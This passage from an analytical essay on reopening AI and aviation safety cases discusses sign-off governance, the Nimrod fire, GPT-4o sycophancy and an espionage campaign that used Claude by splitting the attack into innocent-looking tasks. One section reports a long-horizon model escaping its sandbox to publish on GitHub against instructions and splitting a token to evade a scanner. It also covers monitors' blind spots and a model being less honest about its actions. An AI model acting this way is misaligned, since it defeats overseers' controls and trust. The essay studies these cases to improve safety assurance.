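The people who worked on closing a reopened case know it best, but they are badly placed to sign it off because they have just spent weeks trying to make it succeed. Senior managers are further from the work and can be held responsible, but they too benefit if the product stays on sale. A regulator is more independent but may lack the staff to examine every reopened case.

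British safety law offers two models. Under the rules for offshore oil and gas installations, an operator needs the regulator's acceptance before a material change to its safety case takes effect. The licence conditions for nuclear sites require operators to grade modifications by their significance for safety, so that the most significant ones get the most scrutiny, including independent assessment. Grading would suit an AI developer better, since it might reopen its safety case several times a year. For example, a doubt about typing on phones might need one independent reader, while D1 would go to the board.

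Both models assume that an operator proposes a change and waits for permission, but nobody proposed O. The company can correct for this by treating a newly found use as a proposed change, so that conversations of more than 200 turns need the same approval as a new feature.

AI developers have mostly kept the decision to accept a safety case inside the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. DeepMind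 names three councils as examples but joins them with "and/or", so it is unclear whose refusal would be final. Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

OpenAI's guidelines for training are clearer about refusing sign-off. According to Bu, the reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. One reviewer alone would stop the flawed case 60% of the time, a majority vote would stop it 65% of the time, and vetoes would stop it 94% of the time. Vetoes also cause more needless delay. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound cases, vetoes block 27% of them, compared with 3% under a majority vote.

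Reviewers who share the same evidence and employer are unlikely to be independent, so having several of them helps less than it would if they were. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz objects that everyone with a veto at OpenAI comes from one level of management, and would add board members and technical staff. For the assistant, a clinician from outside the company would probably contribute more than a third executive would.

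Company leaders do sometimes refuse to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. Mowshowitz reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Refusing is harder when users like the product and the harm falls on somebody else, as it does with P.

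Outside assessors can help even if they have no vote. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, describing their role as "complementing our safety cases". Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor, Apollo Research, is placing six people in the company for four months to assess four claims. Two of these are that training didn't reward models for covertly working against their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

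### Restoring access to a long-horizon model

A decision OpenAI made in 2026 closely resembles accepting a reopened safety case. The company had given some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong. Staff told the model to post its results on a training benchmark only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's own instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that confined it, found one, and published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later.

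OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour, and earlier models had given up. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and concluded that it could restore limited access.

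Restoring access gradually was sensible because the users were employees, the model was closely monitored and OpenAI could pause it again. But the published account contains no standard that the evidence had to meet. It also omits the number of replays, the detection rate, and who judged the severity and made the decision. One of the supposedly minor incidents was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill if it hadn't timed out. Another assessor might have classed that as serious.

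The replay also tested old failures, and a monitor that catches known tricks may miss new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions each time. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, but that is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected it. An employee whose session the monitor interrupts can also decide that the alarm was false and let the model continue, so someone who wants the task finished decides whether continuing is safe.

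OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, might have applied, because it covers internal use in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. Buhl and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment. OpenAI's account of the restoration mentions neither a governance framework nor a safety case. Without a standard set in advance, it is hard to tell whether a developer was justified in resuming use or just impatient.

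The next pause had a similar weakness. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much evidence would be enough.

In the autumn, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model. The September guidelines set no standard for restoring access, because they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should first check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, then resume only if senior leadership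 is satisfied with the risk. The checks are specific, but "satisfied" is a vague standard.

A week later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and included a section on resuming frontier training. OpenAI had used its best models to attack the containment, which gave better evidence than replaying old incidents because the models could look for new ways out. By December, OpenAI was proposing that all developers show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check.

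### A sign-off record for O

The company can avoid these gaps by writing down its standard before it sees the results, and H1 already contains a standard. In the record below, clinicians have graded two samples from the logs, and the company has calculated the overall failure rate with Bishop and Povyakalo's formula.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defeater | D1, against S1: the assistant is more likely to fail in long conversations. A data analyst reported O on day 0 |
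| Opened by | Chief risk officer, day 2. S1, H1 and the top claim unsupported |
| Interim status | Restricted. A counsellor follows flagged distress conversations past turn 200. Expires on day 30 |
| Standard | H1's limit of 1 in 500, with 95% confidence. Sample sizes fixed on day 5, before grading |
| Evidence | No seriously harmful reply in 58 conversations of more than 200 turns or in 200 of 21 to 200 turns, one per person |
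| Calculation | With shares of 2.7% and 10%, the overall failure rate is at most about 1 in 670 |
| Outcome | Argument revised. S1 now covers only conversations of up to 20 turns. D1 neither sustained nor refuted, but no premise depends on it |
| Dissent | A clinician objects that transcripts don't show harm that appears after a conversation ends |
| Residual risk | The board's risk committee accepts the clinician's doubt for six months, during which the company will survey users. Likelihood, severity and running total attached |
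| Accepted by | Chief risk officer, an outside clinician and the board's risk committee, day 24. Each could refuse. The head of product gave evidence but had no vote |
| Reopen if | More than 3.8% of distress conversations run past 200 turns, more than 13% last from 21 to 200 turns, clinicians find a seriously harmful reply in the monthly sample, the model or its tools change, or six months pass |
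| Status of the whole case | Open, because of P |

The last line shows that P still leaves S0, and therefore the top claim, unsupported, even though three people have accepted the company's answer to D1 and the counsellor can stop following long conversations. A manager who treated the signatures under D1 as approval of the assistant would be relying on a safety case that is still open.

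## Three changes in use examined as defeaters

In 2004, a project team at the UK Ministry of Defence signed off work on a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force maritime patrol aircraft, with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open". One of these was the kind of fire that destroyed a Nimrod two years later and killed all 14 people on board. The accident probably also involved a use the aircraft was not designed for.

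In 2025, OpenAI found that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and Anthropic found that spies were using its model Claude to break into computer networks. Neither company appears to have published a safety case for the product concerned, and nobody wrote the Nimrod safety case as an Assurance 2.0 argument. The claims labelled R, including the premises that each new use challenged, are therefore reconstructions of what people seem to have relied on, not quotations.

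### The Nimrod and refuelling in the air

The Nimrod entered service in October 1969 with a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) brief, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay. In about 1979, the manufacturer extended the hot ducting to feed an additional air-conditioning pack.

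The Nimrod's original design did not include in-flight refuelling. Brice (2022), a volunteer at the RAF Museum, writes that the ministry ordered refuelling equipment on 13 April 1982, 11 days after the invasion of the Falkland Islands. The first test flight came 17 days later, with some parts scavenged from museums and scrapyards. A refuelled Nimrod could stay on patrol for 19 hours. The manufacturer made the equipment permanent in about 1989, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew its ageing Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

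On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling, and exploded. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, had no doubt that a hot duct ignited the fuel, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling (*The Nimrod Review*, 2009). But most of the wreckage had disappeared, and Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him as calling a leaking coupling "a realistic possibility". If a coupling leaked, the accident had more to do with the aircraft's age than with how the RAF used it.

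Two reconstructed premises matter here:

- R1 (reconstruction): the hazard analysis covers every way in which fuel could reach something hot enough to ignite it.
- R2 (reconstruction): the team has dealt with every hazard it identified, or has good reason to tolerate the risk.

Refuelling counts against R1 because an overflow is another way for fuel to reach the duct, which was already listed as Hazard H73. The inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified" and gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team later classed the risk as "Tolerable". Army Technology quotes the team's leader, George Baber, as saying that they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should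 have graded it higher. The safety case therefore included the hazard but missed its most likely cause, so it had no sound basis for judging how probable a fire was.

The Nimrod's 30 years of flying, which had reassured the people behind the safety case, were weak evidence that refuelling was safe. The aircraft had no refuelling equipment for more than 12 of those years, so those flights would have gone equally well whether or not an overflow could start a fire. The aircraft had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard the leaks as normal.

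Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, this safety case should never have closed, so it would not have needed reopening. With 40% of the hazards still open, R2 was unsupported, and so was the top claim. The rules would have helped less once the project team had classed H73 as "Tolerable", which amounts to accepting a residual risk. Only someone who examined the reasons for accepting H73 could then have found the mistake. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without having read BAE's reports.

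It is harder to say when the change in use should have prompted a review. A paper by AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, warns that modification or "other changes of use" may invalidate earlier hazard analyses. Refuelling was both a modification and a change of use. But the ministry only began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002, so there was no formal case to reopen when the manufacturer made the equipment permanent. The first formal duty to ask about the change came with the 2001–2005 safety case, when refuelling was already routine.

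They had another opportunity in November 2004, when a hot duct ruptured on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". A proper response would have begun with the crews and maintenance engineers, who knew how the RAF refuelled the aircraft and where they had found fuel. Engineers could then have traced where an overflow would run and regraded H73. In the meantime, the RAF could have restricted refuelling, or someone senior enough to weigh the risk against the missions could have openly accepted it. The safety case also did not address why a bay with fuel and a duct at around 400 degrees had no fire suppression, and someone would have had to explain this to close the case.

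### Paper safety and confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls the underlying problem "paper safety", an organisation producing documents about safety at the expense of actual safety. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and, according to the inquiry's figure quoted in the London Review of Books, cost more than £400,000. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew it existed. Haddon-Cave thinks such documents were worse than useless because they made people feel safe.

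Paper safety goes together with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Someone setting out to argue that an aircraft is safe will probably find support for that conclusion and may not look hard for anything else. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended the name "risk case", and endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York that the argument should be "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations in December 2009, including a new approach to safety cases. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

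He also wanted the ministry to stop outsourcing its safety cases. Outsiders who have never worked on an aircraft are likely to miss things, but the ministry's own team classed H73 as "Tolerable". Writing a safety case in-house doesn't protect against confirmation bias, and may make it worse if its writers depend on the product.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, suggested in 2011 that safety cases can do harm, apart from their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections of this kind rest on false premises, such as the belief that developers only ever write a safety case at the end of development, though they accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. Their reply is fair, but Hawkins later wrote in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that some teams do leave the safety case until the end, when it can no longer influence the design and there is more pressure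 to show that the system is safe.

A reopened case is even more prone to this weakness, because the system is already in service, people depend on it, and its developer has told everyone that it is safe. Hawkins proposes changing how people work rather than inventing new notations, and in particular having them look for ways the system may be unsafe. Searching for defeaters does this, but the Nimrod shows that it isn't enough. BAE's open hazards were already a list of doubts, and the people responsible for checking them did not read carefully.

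The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning roughly that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout the system's life. They say Greenblatt has rediscovered the old complaint about paper safety, which applies to much current work on AI because that work argues for safety only at the point of deployment. They compare this with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

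This answer is a defense of safety cases as they ought to be. Greenblatt also worries about what a company will write when it badly wants to release a product, and describing good practice doesn't remove that worry. The Nimrod case can't settle the matter either, because a safety case that prevents an accident attracts no inquiry, so the best-documented examples are failures. Haddon-Cave himself regards safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, now lists the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in an appendix to its guidance for inspectors, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't show that newer safety cases are better.

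A reviewer can check for at least one symptom of paper safety, which is a status that changes without adequate evidence, as when H73 went from "Open" to "Tolerable". For each defeater that a developer has closed, the reviewer can ask what the developer learned between opening and closing it. If the developer learned nothing, somebody probably closed it because the deadline had arrived.

### ChatGPT and personal advice

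On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

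In the same statement, from 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests used in release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research on emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of the release process.

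The premise in question is close to S1 in the invented example:

- R3 (reconstruction): OpenAI's tests before a release represent how people will use ChatGPT.

A model should not give a malicious user what he asks for, but someone asking whether to leave a marriage may be harmed by a model that agrees with everything she says. Tests designed around malicious users can be accurate and still reveal little about the harm from such agreement. The growth of personal advice therefore undercut the inference from good test results that the model was safe to release.

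OpenAI had a warning before the release. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Against this, the company had good scores on its other evaluations and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. It decided to go ahead, and later called this the wrong decision. An Assurance 2.0 reviewer would have recorded the testers' impression as a doubt and asked whether the trial refuted it. It couldn't have done, because people tend to like being agreed with. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a well-behaved update has a 60% chance of pleasing the users in such a trial and a sycophantic one has an 80% chance. On Good's measure, the trial's support for the claim that the update is well behaved is then

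log₁₀(0.6 / 0.8) ≈ −0.12

so the good result would count slightly against the claim. The vague impression was the better evidence.

Both the model and its use changed in the April episode, and restoring the old model reversed only the first change. People kept asking for personal advice, and the restored version had gone through the same kind of testing as the withdrawn one. The changes OpenAI promised in May mainly concerned later releases. It said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. These are good changes, but a formal reopening would also have covered the version people were using that week. R3 would have been unsupported for that version too, until OpenAI had tested it on the new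 kind of conversation.

It is less clear from what OpenAI published that spring whether its tests were also too short. The May statement does not give the length of the test conversations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". One training signal was users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, which can't show where a conversation is heading.

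In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged more explicitly that its safeguards could be less reliable in long exchanges than in short ones. This is defeater D1 again, now confirmed by the developer, so the defeater against R3 was sustained for long conversations. OpenAI did not say how much less reliable the safeguards became or how many conversations were affected, so the admission left open whether ChatGPT was acceptably safe overall.

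In October, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. An overall average could easily hide a share this small. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on software that recognises rare conversations, and it measures how many people were at risk, not how many ChatGPT harmed.

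The October figures also included OpenAI's estimate that its newest models behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Evidence of this kind had been missing, but it does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, which could be far below 5% since the test cases were unusually hard. To close a reopened case, OpenAI would have needed a failure rate for typical long conversations and a maximum acceptable rate set beforehand. Having someone else grade the answers would also have helped.

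By July, outsiders were already comparing the company's statements with its conduct. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) did so after a newspaper reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

A typical safety case for advanced AI might have missed this. Feakins and colleagues point out that sycophancy can cause psychological harm, but some researchers exclude such harm by counting only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under that definition, personal advice would fall outside the safety case's top claim and could not defeat it. A developer may reasonably write a separate argument about catastrophes, as long as it doesn't present that as an argument that the product is safe.

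### The espionage campaign and the claim of no uplift

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers pretended to work for security firms and gave Claude tasks that looked legitimate individually. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

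The published template for a cyber-misuse safety case, which Barrett and colleagues used for their study of confidence, contains a claim that this campaign seems to contradict. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the system would give no uplift, or added ability, to attackers who use conventional methods "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". Anthropic had not made that claim about Claude. On the contrary, Anthropic had recently argued that AI models had become useful for cyber operations "both for good and for ill". The campaign therefore didn't defeat any argument of Anthropic's that rested on the claim, but it shows what would have happened to a developer who had relied on one:

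- R4 (reconstruction): Claude would give no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.

R4 is easy to rebut because it is so strong. It covers every realistic setting, so one counter-example is enough. It also covers a model without safeguards, whereas these attackers had to deceive a model with safeguards to get its help. If they still gained an advantage, they would almost certainly have gained at least as much without the safeguards.

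Claude did most of the work in this attack, but it did not necessarily make the attack more successful. Uplift is the difference between what the attackers achieved with the model and what the same people could have done without it. This group was well resourced and relied mostly on freely available tools, and it might have broken into the same few organisations by employing more staff. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

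Claude probably did reduce the human labour the attack required. In one example sequence from Anthropic, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If saved labour counts as uplift, R4 is almost certainly false, provided that Anthropic's account is accurate. If only additional successful attacks count, it is less clear whether R4 is false. Defining uplift in the template in terms of time, cost or success would have avoided this difficulty. The invented company had to define "represent" for the same reason.

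The account itself also calls for caution. Anthropic does not name the victims or give technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. It does not explain how it calculated the 80–90%, beyond saying that it analysed the pace, number and pattern of requests. It can also see only what people do with Claude. If that were half of the campaign's work and people did all the rest, an AI share of 85% of the visible work would be about 43% of the whole. Anthropic also suggests, without giving evidence, that the case probably reflects how other companies' models behave.

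An alarming account might help Anthropic commercially, since it recommends AI for cyber defence in the same report, but it was also admitting that spies had used its product successfully. Its admission that Claude made things up is some evidence that the report is honest. On balance, the report gives a credible reason to think R4 is false, so no one can rely on R4 unless they can show that the attackers gained nothing.

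No number of further tests is likely to rescue a claim as strong as R4 once there is a credible counter-example from real use. A developer would have to stop arguing that the model can't help attackers and argue instead that safeguards keep the risk acceptable, as Clymer and colleagues do in their example. The new argument would need a different premise:

- R5 (reconstruction): the developer's safeguards will detect and stop attackers before they cause unacceptable harm.

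The campaign also counts against R5. Because each task looked legitimate in isolation, tests of whether Claude refuses individual harmful requests could not have shown whether it could be led through an attack in pieces. The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. They also cannot judge whether the ten-day investigation was fast enough without knowing how much harm the attackers did in that time.

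Anthropic responded by improving its software for detecting cyber misuse, and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Formally reopening the safety case would have required it to show that these measures work. For example, a red team could have run campaigns made up of harmless-looking parts, using disguises the engineers had not seen, and measured how far each campaign got before detection. Anthropic would also have needed to decide in advance how much progress before detection was unacceptable. Its published reason for continuing to release such models is that the same abilities are crucial for defence. This may well be a good reason to accept some risk, but it is not evidence about how large the risk is.

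One campaign does not establish a usage pattern, but Anthropic had reported an earlier case of AI-assisted intrusions in the summer, with people more closely involved. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malware research, also links to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 and lists 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to groups it tracks. The labels don't show how many of these groups carried out intrusions, but a developer could no longer treat this general kind of misuse as an isolated event.

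### What the three cases have in common

The table sets the cases side by side. The assumed uses are reconstructions, as are the premises.

| | Nimrod | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed use (reconstruction) | Patrols in which refuelling adds no new source of fire | Malicious requests and short exchanges | Legitimate programming and security work, with misuse visible in single requests |
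| Observed use | Routine refuelling in the air and heavy use of ageing aircraft | Deeply personal advice, sometimes in long conversations | A campaign of intrusions, divided into harmless-looking tasks |
| Premise attacked (reconstruction) | R1: the analysis covers every way a fire could start | R3: the tests represent use | R4: no uplift, even without safeguards |
| How it fails | Overlooked cause of a listed hazard | Undercut inference | Rebutted claim |
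| Response | Hazard H73 classed as "Tolerable" before the accident | Model rolled back, then new tests for later releases | Accounts banned, detection improved |
| What reopening required | Advice from crews, a new grading of H73, changes to the aircraft or limits on refuelling | Tests of the version in service, including long conversations | A new argument from safeguards, tested on whole campaigns |

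The kind of defeater is a fairly good guide to the repair. An overlooked cause means re-examining the hazard and perhaps changing the machine. An undercut inference requires evidence from the conditions that the tests left out, and the original claim may survive. A rebutted claim must be dropped, along with any argument that depends on it. But the kind of defeater is a poor guide to urgency, since the most harmful of the three was an entry on a list of hazards and looked the most routine.

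Better monitoring of use would have helped mainly with Claude, where the attackers were hiding what they were doing. RAF crews knew that they refuelled Nimrods in the air, and OpenAI could see that people were asking for personal advice. In both organisations, either the people who knew about the use did not maintain the safety argument, or nobody had asked them what the use meant for it. A company with excellent usage logs could make the same mistake.

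All three failures also came from combinations of things that looked acceptable separately. The Nimrod's fire risk built up over about 20 years through the duct, the air-conditioning pack and the refuelling equipment. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in its April update had each looked beneficial but may together have produced sycophancy. Claude's attackers divided their work so that no single task would give them away. Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claim about hazards requires the developer to consider them in combination, but this quickly becomes impractical, since ten features or conditions can combine in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Records of use can make the task manageable because they show which combinations people create. For the invented assistant, the developer would check whether the people who have conversations of more than 200 turns are also the ones who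 ask it to write to their former partners.
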